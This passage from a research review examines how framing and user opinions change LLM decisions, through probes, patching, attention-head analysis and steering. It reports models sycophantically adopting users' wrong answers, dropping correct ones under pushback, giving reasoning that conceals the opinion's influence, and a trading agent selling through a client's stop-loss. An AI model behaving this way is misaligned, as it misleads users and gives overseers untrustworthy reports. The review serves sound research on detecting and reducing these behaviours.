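Loss wording in the latest request alone raised the probability by 11 points, while a loss-framed history alone raised it by 25. The history includes the agent's own replies, and when Margolin replaced these with scripted agreement in a related set of runs, the probability rose by 15 points. A vector that represents only the latest message leaves out most of the framing effect.

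The gain-framed history raised the probability almost as much as the loss-framed one, although gain wording led to far fewer trades in the actual runs. The probability measure therefore fails to capture much of the difference between gain and loss framing that the experiment was meant to explain.

The random directions were also not a fair control for the decision direction. One of the 3,840 dimensions in the model's residual stream, dimension 2339, has a far larger value than the others. It made up most of the decision direction in half of the tests, even though its difference between the two groups of agents was mostly noise. A random vector of the same length is spread over all dimensions, so it pushed the rest of the residual stream about three times harder.

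Margolin later removed this dimension from a similar direction and from its random control, and steered the model away from complying. Actual compliance fell from 51 to 45 per cent at the first request and from 39 to 29 per cent at the second. With random directions, it fell only to 49 and 38 per cent. This is better evidence that a direction built from decisions affects the choice, but the effect is modest.

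Directions built from wording failed at layer 12 but may work at other layers. In an exploratory test at layer 16, adding the activation difference produced by a blame message raised the probability of complying from 36 to 50 per cent, about as much as the message itself did. Margolin chose this layer after trying 20, which makes a chance success more likely. When Margolin added the difference throughout five full runs, the agent complied with 13 per cent of requests, compared with 5 per cent without it and 33 per cent with the blame wording.

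Margolin also made directions from long lists of emotional phrases, such as "We lost everything", and added them at layer 22, again chosen after a sweep. At one saved decision, directions for loss, gain, blame and credit all made the agent sell through a client's stop-loss in 9 or 10 out of 10 replies, compared with 1 without steering and none with a random direction. Over five whole runs, however, the agent with the loss direction refused all 30 requests in words, while the one with the gain direction went along with 10 and traded. The refusals stayed in the conversation, so the model read them before its next decision. Testing a vector on a single decision may therefore be a poor way to predict its effect over a long interaction.

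### Framings of values, time and mental health

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, built a benchmark called Fragile with 24,070 decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. Its framings vary which values are emphasised, whether consequences are presented as immediate or long-term, and how vividly an option is described, rather than gains and losses. Changing the emphasised values may not preserve the facts. In one example, a post "with harmful ideology" becomes a contested idea that opens a debate.

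The flip rate is the share of decisions that differ from the model's original choice. Value framing produced flip rates of 36 to 47 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 18 to 22 per cent for ordinary paraphrases. Time framing produced flip rates of 23 to 38 per cent, compared with 16 to 23 per cent for paraphrases. Vivid language had no more effect than a paraphrase. Part of the measured sensitivity to framing therefore comes from rewording alone.

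Simple attempts to reduce the problem mostly raised the flip rate. An instruction to judge objectively raised it to between 51 and 53 per cent. Contrastive activation steering also increased instability. In Mistral, for example, the share of cases in which both the decision and its probability stayed stable fell from 65 to 48 per cent. Adding random noise to the activations raised the overall flip rate in all three models, to about 36 per cent.

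The interventions may have disturbed the models' decisions generally, as the noise did, rather than making the models more sensitive to the frames. With two options, two unrelated sets of evenly split answers would disagree about half the time. The instruction produced flip rates near that level even for vivid language, which had little effect on its own. Hwang and colleagues note that the prompt-based methods often shifted the answers to the original prompts too.

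Valign, the paper's own method, combines three changes. A system prompt tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and rely on its core values. Valign then adds a value direction, taken from the model's activations when it is asked about the values it uses to make decisions. Finally, Valign removes four directions that capture most of the activation differences caused by time framing and vivid language.

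Comparing Valign with a value instruction in the system prompt alone separates some of the effect of the wording from that of the changes to the activations:

| Overall flip rate | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 28.6% | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| Value instruction only | 20.8% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| Full Valign | 13.2% | 18.2% | 21.1% |

The instruction accounts for nearly all of the improvement in Qwen but about half in Llama, so the activation changes have a clearer role in Llama. Tests of Llama with one component left out show that the activation changes partly counteract each other. For time framing, the flip rate was 30.2 per cent with no intervention and 13.3 per cent with the full method. It was 45.6 per cent without the final removal step and 12.5 per cent without the value direction, so the removal step mainly offset the harm that the value direction caused. The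 value direction helped with value framing, where leaving it out raised the flip rate from 12.8 to 28.7 per cent.

The removal step itself seems useful. For time framing in Llama, the flip rate was 21.2 per cent with the instruction alone and 12.5 per cent with the instruction and the removal step. The removed directions come from differences in wording, so removing directions of this kind from the activations can help. Removing four random directions would be a closer control than adding noise.

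In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) found that context strongly affects how seven instruction-tuned models interpret a person's distress. They rewrote each of 653 messages in five ways, for example turning a person's remark about feeling emotionally unsettled into a clinical note beginning "Patient reports". They then recorded how often the models read more into the situation than the message supported. Their appendix reports that clinical notes raised this rate from 35 to 96 per cent in Gemma-9B, but their main text gives the rate for clinical notes as 63 per cent. Some of the change may not be bias, because a clinical note may reasonably call for more interpretation than a personal remark.

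Probes predicted the type of response with 72 to 83 per cent balanced accuracy under a framing they had not seen in training. A classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the prompt scored 89 to 94 per cent, so the wording may supply much of the information. Bedoui and colleagues then built a direction by contrasting the models' restrained responses with their more interpretive ones, and subtracted it. Moderate steering reduced over-interpretation in several models, especially Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5B, without making many more replies disengaged. Stronger steering partly reversed the improvement in several models. They used only 50 prompts per model and reported no comparison with random directions.

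### Why directions built from choices may work better

The average difference between two wordings contains everything the model represents differently about them, including properties that don't affect its choice. For example, Margolin used a sparse autoencoder and found that dozens of features at layer 12 distinguished loss from gain wording, but none distinguished agents that complied from those that did not. From layer 24 onwards, 17 to 24 features separated the two groups of agents, and most of these features were not framing features.

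A direction built from the model's choices comes from activations that predict those choices, so it is more likely to lie along something the later layers use. For the same reason, it may control the choice under every wording without changing the difference between wordings, which limits what it can show about a bias.

For example, in the fine-tuned version of the two-number model, the neutral vector is (1, 0), the framed vector is (1, 2), and the readout is (1, 0.5), so the two logit differences are 1 and 2. Four other prompts, in which option A is either clearly better or clearly worse, with and without the frame, have the vectors (2, 0), (2, 2), (−2, 0) and (−2, 2). The model chooses A in the first two and B in the others. The difference between the averages of these two groups is (4, 0), whose only nonzero component represents the option's merits. Adding a quarter of it to the original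 neutral and framed vectors raises their logit differences to 2 and 3. The model is now more likely to choose A in both cases, but the framing bias is still 1.

None of the studies that steered with choice-based directions measured whether steering narrowed the gap between matched gain and loss prompts. Zhu and colleagues changed risk-taking in general, Margolin changed compliance, and Bedoui and colleagues changed how much the models interpreted. A more specific direction would come from comparing prompts where the frame changed the model's choice with prompts where it did not, as Gupta and colleagues did for sycophancy and other cues.

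The experiments also differ in where they steered, not only in how they built their directions. Walsh and Barkett steered only the last token at layer 18, while Zhu and colleagues steered every token and searched for the best layer. Margolin's loss direction acted at layer 12 and the decision direction at layer 24. Some of the apparent advantage of choice-based directions could come from steering at later layers, at more token positions or with greater strength.

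No study here compares a base model with its fine-tuned version, so this work can't show whether tuning created or strengthened the framing effect. The closest evidence comes from Itzhak and colleagues, who found that the certainty effect increased after tuning. Repeating the steering experiments on both versions of one model, with the same matched gain and loss prompts, would show whether tuning made the choice depend more on the frame.

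## Sycophancy: where the user's opinion overrides the model's answer

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with a wrong answer that the user has stated, abandons a correct answer when the user merely asks "Are you sure?", or praises poor work. The first behaviour is the easiest to trace inside a model, because the user names a particular wrong answer and researchers can compare its logit with that of the correct one. Unlike the framing experiments, several of these studies also include base models.

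### Layer by layer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models of about seven billion parameters multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The plain prompt contained only the question. The opinion prompt added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", which named one of the three wrong options at random. The models picked the user's option 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with a range of 46.6 to 95.1 per cent across models. These rates include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway, so they overstate how often the opinion changed the answer.

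Whether users described themselves as beginners or experts made little difference. When the prompt attributed the opinion to someone else ("they believe"), agreement fell by 13.6 percentage points on average, and expertise began to matter. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 24 per cent of opinions from third-person beginners and 35 per cent of those from third-person experts. This gap is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the models do not represent expertise.

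To follow the answer through the layers, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens and rescaled the logits of the four options:

score(x) = [logit(x) − lowest logit] / [highest logit − lowest logit].

In Llama, layers 1 to 10 favoured neither the correct answer nor the user's. The model's preferences under the two prompts diverged at around layers 16 to 19, with a growing preference for the correct answer under the plain prompt and for the user's answer under the opinion prompt. The correct answer never gained a strong lead when the opinion was present, so the opinion seems to prevent a preference for the correct answer from forming, rather than overturning it afterwards.

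The researchers also describe a second stage, in which the internal representations diverge more deeply. Their evidence is that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, stays near zero until the late layers and then rises sharply. But they calculated it from the logit lens's output, so it also grows when the model becomes more confident. For example, if the model gives two options probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent under one prompt, and 40 and 60 under the other, the divergence is 0.08. If later layers multiply all the logits by five, the probabilities become 88 and 12 per cent, and 12 and 88. The divergence rises to 1.56, although the more probable option is the same as before for each prompt.

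They then swapped activations at the layer where the divergence peaked, which in Llama was the last of its 32 layers. Copying the plain prompt's activations into the opinion run reduced sycophancy by 36 per cent. The reverse copy raised it to 47 per cent, about how often Llama agreed when it actually read a first-person opinion. Like the late-layer patches in the Knobe experiment, this one transfers the effect wherever in the model it arose, so the results don't locate its source, even though they seem to pass the tests of removal and insertion.

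### Opinion heads and answer-retrieval heads

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the user's opinion from the ordinary process of choosing an answer. It uses science questions that a model answered correctly alone but got wrong after reading a user's opinion. In one example, the correct answer is D, helium, but the user says it is B, hydrogen. A third prompt contains no opinion but swaps the labels, so that helium becomes B. The model answers B to both the opinion prompt and the swapped prompt, but only in the first is it following the user. In the second, B is the correct answer.

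The researchers copied the final token's residual stream from the plain run into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time. They measured recovery, which, like faithfulness, is the share of the difference in m between the plain run and the run being patched that the patch restores. Here m compares the logits of the original answer and the new one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, recovery in the label-swapped run was near zero up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17, so the model starts to retrieve its answer there. In the opinion run, recovery began to rise around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the final token several layers before the model retrieves an answer. Retrieval begins after layer 17 in Mistral-7B and after layer 27 in Gemma-2-9B.

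Patching individual attention heads revealed two groups. The later heads affected the answer in both the opinion run and the label-swapped run, and their effect sizes in the two runs were strongly correlated (0.85). Chen and colleagues call the strongest of these answer-retrieval heads. They call some earlier heads, which had a large effect only when there was an opinion, opinion heads. Linear probes on the opinion heads could decode the user's answer but not the correct answer. Probes on the retrieval heads could decode whichever answer the model was about to give.

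Every question in the test set produced sycophantic agreement before any intervention. Restoring a few opinion heads to their state in the plain run removed most of it. The researchers also set the heads' outputs to zero, which doesn't require a second prompt:

| Model | Agreement after restoring opinion heads | Largest accuracy gain under an opinion from zeroing one head | Largest plain accuracy loss from zeroing one head |
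|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

Zeroing several heads together removed most of Llama's sycophantic agreement with little loss of plain accuracy. The other two models spread the user's opinion over more heads.

This is good evidence that removing the opinion heads reduces the bias, and the label-swapped prompt shows that these heads do more than help choose a letter. The evidence on side effects is narrower, because plain accuracy covers only questions that the model already answered correctly and reliably, and the researchers ranked the heads partly by how well they preserved it. They report no comparison with zeroing random heads and no tests of other abilities. They also didn't test whether inserting the opinion heads' outputs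 into a plain run creates the bias.

The same heads seem to be involved when the user gives an opinion in other ways. Eight of the ten strongest were also among the ten strongest for free-form trivia questions, and for conversations in which the user rejected the model's first answer and proposed another. The overlap was also eight out of ten when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element", so the heads don't just copy a letter or word.

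The opinion heads may instead carry a pointer to the user's preferred answer. When the researchers moved a retrieval head's output to an unrelated trivia question, the original question's wrong answer became considerably more likely. Moving an opinion head's output had only about a fifth of the effect, as we would expect if later layers need the original prompt to resolve the pointer.

When the user pushed back without proposing an answer, the model used a largely different set of heads. Only four of the ten strongest heads were the same, and several of the new ones carried the model's original correct answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads suppress that answer. An intervention that stops a model from adopting a user's stated answer may therefore not stop it from abandoning its own when asked "Are you sure?"

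### Whether the correct answer forms first

Both studies find that Llama's final token begins to favour the correct answer around layer 17 when the user gives no opinion, and the user's answer at about the same depth when they do. Chen and colleagues add that information about the opinion has already reached the final token by then, but the logit lens does not show it because the final readout cannot yet use it. Neither study finds a stage at which the final token clearly favours the correct answer and then stops favouring it.

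Both results are averages, however, so the pattern could differ for individual questions. They also describe only the final token. The model may still hold information about the correct answer at the tokens where the options appear, and the retrieval heads may copy from the wrong option.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models detect the user's error but then override that detection. As one piece of evidence, Pandey compares wrong opinions that a model accepted with ones it rejected. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between their average logit differences peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 and fell to 8.9 by the final layer. Pandey interprets this as a correct judgement that later layers override. But the large gap in the middle layers shows only that accepted and rejected opinions already differed greatly there, not that the model favoured the correct answer on the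 questions where it later agreed. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was largest at the final layer, so there was no later drop to interpret as an override.

### A circuit shared with lying

Pandey's main claim is that sycophancy and lying use the same attention heads. The sycophancy prompts state a right or wrong answer and ask "Am I correct?" The "factual lying" prompts ask whether a statement is true or false, so the model judges false statements but doesn't have to lie itself. A separate set of prompts instructs the model to lie.

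For each head, Pandey calculated

importance = length of (mean output on wrong answers − mean output on right answers),

and compared the top heads for the two tasks. The number of top heads was roughly the square root of the total, so chance would produce an overlap of about one. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40 to 87 per cent of the top heads were shared. The rank correlations over all heads were 0.80 to 0.97.

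This measure shows how much a head's output changes, not whether the change affects the answer. Pandey therefore also patched heads one by one in three models and compared the 15 with the largest effects:

| Model | Shared heads by output change | Shared heads by patching | Correlation of patching effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 of 19 | 11 of 15 | 0.93 |
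| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 of 32 | 3 of 15 | 0.49 |

In Llama, the tasks share three of their 15 most important heads. That is still well above the roughly 0.2 expected by chance, but the causal test gives much weaker support for a shared circuit in this model, which Wang and Chen and their colleagues also studied.

Overlap in output changes can also arise because some heads produce large outputs whatever the task. Gemma-3-27B had an overlap 70 times chance, but the shared heads' outputs pointed in almost unrelated directions. Pandey attributes this to unusually large outputs in the first layer and left the model out of the head-level analysis. In Gemma-2-2B, unrelated sentiment and topic tasks produced overlaps of four to seven times chance, compared with twelve times chance for sycophancy and factual judgement.

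Correlations were higher for the connections between heads. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of patching 275 connections correlated at 0.993 between sycophancy and factual judgement, and the corresponding correlations in Phi-4 were at least 0.988. However, the model has to judge a claim in both tasks, so these connections might belong to a general mechanism for accepting or rejecting claims.

Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy on factual statements rose only from 69 to 70 per cent. These heads seem to reduce a wrong opinion's influence on the answer, whereas Chen and colleagues' opinion heads help carry the opinion to the answer. The two sets of heads differ because Pandey compared wrong opinions with right ones to find the shared heads, while Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion. Silencing the shared heads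 had the opposite effect in Qwen3-8B, reducing agreement by 61 points in a model that had originally agreed with every wrong opinion tested.

The unchanged factual accuracy is a problem for Pandey's interpretation. If the model could detect false statements only through these heads, silencing them should have made it worse at judging such statements. Either the model has other ways to detect false statements, or the heads mainly pass on a judgement made elsewhere.

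The overlap doesn't show whether the model represents the user's opinion as wrong when it agrees, because Pandey averaged over wrong opinions whether or not the model accepted them. Gemma-2-2B rejected most of these opinions, so a signal of error in the average could come mainly from the rejected ones. A better test would look for the signal only on questions that the model answers correctly alone but gets wrong when the prompt includes the opinion.

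The evidence from Qwen3-8B is stronger because the model agreed with the user every time. A probe trained on its activations to distinguish wrong opinions from right ones also distinguished false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85. So its activations contained information about the error even though it agreed. This doesn't show that the model used that information, or that it made anything like a decision to agree against its own judgement.

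### Base models and the source of the pressure

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) examine whether fine-tuning causes this behaviour, mostly using juries of other models instead of a single user. They selected 400 humanities questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly with more than 80 per cent confidence, then added arguments from three other models for a wrong answer. They define yield as the share of questions on which the activation at layer 25 is closer to the average for the wrong answer than to the average for the correct one.

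| Source of the wrong answer | Yield |
|---|---|
| One insistent user | 44.0% |
| Three unnamed perspectives | 35.8% |
| Three unnamed perspectives, plus a line saying that they agree | 81.0% |
| Three named models, plus the same kind of line | 75.8% |
| Three named models, presented in the assistant's own turns | 97.8% |
| Three named models, presented as the output of a tool | 98.0% |

Padding the single user's message to the length of the jury prompt raised yield only to 45.5 per cent, so length doesn't explain the difference. The statement that everyone agrees matters far more than the names. When one of the three named models argued for the correct answer, yield in the user's turn fell from 75.8 to 5.3 per cent.

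A single user's influence was 34 per cent in biology and 65.5 per cent in science questions that required calculation. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that a model can more easily check a claim against a stored fact than against an answer it has to work out.

Base models yielded to the juries too:

| Family | Jury in the user's turn: base, tuned | Jury in the assistant's turns: base, tuned |
|---|---|---|
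| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9%, 75.8% | 100.0%, 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.2%, 87.2% | 96.3%, 100.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.5%, 15.2% | 56.9%, 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8%, 8.3% | 92.1%, 43.2% |

Each version's rate covers the questions it answered confidently on its own. On questions that both versions answered confidently, the base model yielded at least as often as the fine-tuned one in 10 of 12 comparisons. Preference training therefore can't be the only source of this behaviour, and fine-tuning seems to have reduced it considerably in Gemma and Qwen.

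The result doesn't directly apply to a single user's opinion, since Kumarappan and Mujoo didn't compare base and tuned models under that kind of pressure. Gupta and colleagues included a user's suggested answer among their cues, and four of their five base models changed far fewer answers across all the cues than the tuned versions did. The form of the prompt may explain much of the difference. The jury prompt repeats the wrong letter several times and ends with "The correct answer is (". A model trained to continue text is likely to repeat that letter, whether or not it tends to defer to people.

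Wang and colleagues' results also suggest copying. Three of their models, OPT, Pythia and Falcon, had no instruction tuning, yet they agreed with first-person opinions from self-described beginners or experts 51 to 91 per cent of the time. Their accuracy under these prompts was at most about 15 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

Chen and colleagues compared individual heads in the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced the user's opinion with a bare statement, "The answer is (B)", because a base model may not treat "I" as referring to a user. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in both versions. The late heads had almost the same effects in both versions, but the tuned model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

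The researchers conclude that fine-tuning amplifies existing opinion heads while leaving answer retrieval almost unchanged. This fits the view that pretraining supplies the mechanism, but the doubling is probably an overestimate. The heads were chosen because they scored highest in the tuned model, which biases the comparison in its favour, and the fitted slope across all early heads was only 1.33. Each score is also a fraction of that model's own change in logit difference, so these heads account for a larger share of the opinion's effect after tuning, but the total effect may not have grown.

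Later training can reduce sycophancy without removing the heads Pandey identified. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share the same base weights, but sycophancy fell from 39 per cent in the first to 3.5 per cent in the second, while the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also traced the effect to the middle layers with a patching experiment. In tuned Llama, restoring the plain run's activations at layers 10 to 12 had no effect. Recovery began at layer 14, and patching at layer 18 or later restored about 97 per cent of the probability that the correct answer had lost. Attention accounted for the effect within these layers, and the MLP blocks made no detectable contribution.

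This looks earlier than the late-layer effect that Wang and colleagues describe, but they patched the last layer, which couldn't have shown where the effect began. It fits much better with the sequence Chen and colleagues describe, in which the opinion arrives from about layer 12 and retrieval starts at layer 17. Kumarappan and Mujoo didn't use a label-swapped prompt, so their range of layers probably includes both steps.

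They also argue that pressure works mainly by suppressing features linked to sound reasoning. On 50 questions, restoring the features that had weakened at layer 19 reduced the probability of the wrong answer by 15.6 points, compared with 2.3 points for resetting the features that had strengthened. But the probability of the correct answer rose by only 1.8 points, because most of the lost probability went to the other wrong answers. Layer 19 also comes after retrieval has begun, so features for the correct reasoning may be weak there because the model has already retrieved another answer.

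### What changes when the model writes out its reasoning

The experiments so far mostly forced an immediate answer. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, compared immediate answers with answers that followed written reasoning. The opinion came either from the user or from "a Stanford professor". The table covers factual and mathematical questions that the models had answered correctly without an opinion, and gives the percentage on which they switched to the suggested wrong answer:

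| Model | User's opinion: immediate → reasoned | Professor's opinion: immediate → reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51 → 25 | 51 → 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38 → 8 | 84 → 21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 → 14 | 50 → 23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32 → 24 | 77 → 44 |
| o3-mini | 5 → 1 | 22 → 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 → 17 | 16 → 25 |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five of the six models but increased it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The professor's opinion influenced the models more than the user's did in most cases, which is further evidence that models can respond to authority.

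To see when the answer changed, Feng and colleagues divided the written reasoning of the three open models into ten parts and applied a version of the logit lens with a fitted correction for each layer. When reasoning introduced sycophancy, the model initially favoured its original answer and gradually moved towards the suggested one; when reasoning removed sycophancy, it moved in the opposite direction. Sorting the cases by their final answers guarantees part of this pattern, but the model initially favoured the answer it later abandoned, so the first output token did not settle the outcome.

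Zeroing the opinion heads might therefore work less well when a model reasons at length. Chen and colleagues traced how the opinion reaches the token just before an immediate answer. During written reasoning, the model can attend to the opinion again at every new token, and it also attends to its own earlier sentences, which the opinion may already have influenced.

The influence can also be hard to see in the written reasoning. Its length, vocabulary and sentence structure changed little when the prompt contained an opinion. Even when the model recovered from an initial lean towards the suggested answer, it usually didn't mention the opinion. When it ended up agreeing on a factual question, its reasoning most often supported another answer, or none, before it suddenly switched to the suggested one. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggested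 answer. On questions without a correct answer, it tended to list only the advantages of the suggested option.

Feng and colleagues call some of these justifications deceptive. The texts show that a plausible argument can hide the effect of the user's opinion, but a mistake that leads to the user's answer isn't evidence that the model made it on purpose. Replacing the faulty step with a correct one and letting the model continue would at least show whether the final answer depended on the mistake.

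## Sycophancy: steering against it without losing justified corrections

A useful edit against sycophancy would stop a model from accepting a user's mistakes but still let it accept valid corrections. The replies can look the same in both cases, so a fixed edit can work only if the model's activations differ between the two cases.

### One direction or several

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate directions for three behaviours. Sycophantic agreement is repeating a user's false claim, genuine agreement is repeating a true one, and sycophantic praise is flattering the user, whatever the answer. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model replies "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5", the reply contains both sycophantic agreement and praise. They used arithmetic and simple facts that the model got right when asked neutrally,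 so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to 0.07, and the directions distinguished the two kinds almost perfectly. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Some of the separation between the two agreement directions could reflect the model's knowledge of the facts. The two kinds of agreement differ in whether the claim is true, so a model that represents "18 − 12 = 5" as false would separate them even if it agreed for the same reason in both cases.

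Steering provides a causal test. In Qwen3-30B, adding the sycophantic-agreement direction changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and the next most affected behaviour by 1.0. In Llama-3.1-8B, the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

For the two kinds of agreement, however, a single direction could have produced the same result. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. The researchers pushed it towards agreement, which could raise only sycophantic agreement, and away from agreement, which could lower only genuine agreement. Their test on TruthfulQA questions is more informative because the model endorsed the user's misinformation in 49.8 per cent of its answers before steering, so that rate could rise or fall. In that test, each direction still affected its own kind of agreement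 more than the other kind, by a factor of 2.9 for genuine agreement and 4.5 for sycophantic agreement. This supports two directions, but the separation is weaker than in the controlled tests.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested removal in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a cruder direction, the average activation before the model disagreed minus the average before it agreed. The model saw each topic twice, with the user taking opposite sides. On topics such as whether cats are better than dogs, it agreed with both sides, 93 per cent of the time on average. Steering cut this agreement by 89 per cent, but it also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 20 per cent. A test with only false statements would not have revealed this second effect, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

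The two kinds of agreement occupied different regions of activation space, but Buchan's direction overlapped about equally with both. The side effect also depended on the prompt. At half the steering strength, agreement with true statements fell by 3 per cent when the prompt asked the model to chat like a friend, but from 100 to 70 per cent under a neutral prompt. The model showed hardly any sycophancy under the neutral prompt, so steering every conversation would reduce agreement with true statements most in the conversations that least need steering.

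Sycophancy about facts may also differ from sycophancy about opinions. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied conversations in which a model first corrects a false claim or stays neutral on an opinion, and the user then pushes back. They trained a probe on one kind of conversation and tested it on both:

| Measure | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
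|---|---|---|
| AUROC on facts: probe trained on facts, on opinions | 0.98, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.70 |
| AUROC on opinions: probe trained on opinions, on facts | 0.93, 0.91 | 0.92, 0.61 |
| Cosine between the two steering directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |

Steering followed the same pattern. In Gemma, either direction worked about equally well on both kinds of sycophancy. In Llama, steering with each kind's own direction changed factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 59, while steering with the other kind's direction changed them by 11 and 19. So the number of sycophancy directions seems to depend on the model.

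Steering Llama with both directions, each at its own strength, reduced factual sycophancy to 9 per cent and opinion sycophancy to 7 per cent. With one combined direction, the rates were 11 and 14 per cent. Searching over two strengths covers many more settings than searching over one, which may explain part of the improvement.

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divide sycophancy by motive into warmth, seeking approval and avoiding conflict. They used system prompts to give Gemma-2 a persona for each motive in 948 situations. From layer 14 onwards, a probe separated the three perfectly, although the replies were hard to tell apart. The probe may have been detecting the persona prompts, much as the first *CogBias* probes detected an added instruction. When only the situation suggested a motive, a new probe still reached 96.7 per cent, but it could have been detecting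 the kind of pressure in the text.

Adding eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98 per cent of the behavioural change for approval-seeking, 86 per cent for warmth and 40 per cent for conflict avoidance. Removing such directions from a persona run had less than 7 per cent of the effect of zeroing the whole layer, after subtracting the effect of random directions. Zeroing a layer is so disruptive that almost any targeted removal would look small beside it. Jain and colleagues attribute the weak effect to redundancy. They also found that the three motives share one dominant direction, so a probe can distinguish kinds of sycophancy that don't need separate interventions.

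### Steering a few attention heads

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained probes on the residual stream, the MLP blocks and each attention head to distinguish conversations where the model changed its answer from those where it kept it. In Gemma-3-4B, probe accuracy reached 99.6 per cent in the residual stream and 97.3 per cent in the MLP blocks. Only a small group of heads, in the middle layers, scored highly. The conversations included the model's second answer, so an apology may have revealed the outcome to the probes.

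The researchers then steered each component along its probe's direction, away from giving way. The results on TruthfulQA were:

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B: right answers abandoned | Gemma-3-4B: accuracy before → after pushback | Llama-3.2-3B: right answers abandoned | Llama-3.2-3B: accuracy before → after pushback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 52.4 → 42.6% | 51.7% | 51.8 → 37.2% |
| Attention heads | 34.4% | 54.8 → 53.6% | 25.0% | 51.2 → 49.3% |
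| Random directions in heads | 45.1% | 50.0 → 42.7% | 42.7% | 54.2 → 39.0% |
| MLP block | 43.9% | 50.0 → 39.6% | 44.4% | 53.8 → 39.8% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 51.8 → 46.9% | 44.2% | 52.4 → 39.0% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 62.8 → 48.1% | 37.5% | 58.5 → 48.2% |

Only the heads clearly outperformed random directions in both models. In Llama, random directions produced about a third of the reduction, so roughly two thirds depended on the choice of direction.

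The table also allows a check on whether steering made the models stubborn. Let a be the accuracy before pushback, k the share of right answers abandoned and c the share of wrong answers corrected. Then

accuracy after pushback = a(1 − k) + (1 − a)c.

Solving for c shows that Gemma corrected 24 per cent of its wrong answers without steering and 39 per cent with it. Llama's rate fell from 25 to 22 per cent. Head steering reduced sycophancy with little or no loss of corrections, which is the most encouraging result so far.

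The Gemma result is less certain than the Llama one. The TruthfulQA percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, in which case Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 right answers before steering and 31 of 90 afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama went from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84. Llama improved much less on other benchmarks. Its rate of abandoned right answers fell from 63.9 to 58.8 per cent on MMLU and from 53.4 to 46.7 per cent on harder school science questions. Gemma's rate fell from 52.0 to 44.4 per cent on MMLU, slightly more than on TruthfulQA, but only from 52.4 to 51.5 per cent on the science questions.

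The 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's disagreement and the model's own apology. They may not be the opinion heads that Chen, Ying and colleagues found, because in that study a largely different set of heads mattered when the user pushed back without proposing an answer.

### Graded features and borrowed directions

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) replaced the single direction with a selection of sparse-autoencoder features. They had a model rewrite a neutral reply into three increasingly sycophantic versions and three increasingly opposed ones. They kept the features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose average activation never fell from one step to the next on either side of neutral.

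A classifier using these graded features sorted replies into sycophantic, neutral and rejecting with 98.3 per cent accuracy. A classifier using unfiltered features did equally well on similar data, but its accuracy dropped to between 90.0 and 96.7 per cent on three new sets of scenarios, where the first classifier scored at least 98.3 per cent. Selecting features by grade therefore seems to help detection generalise.

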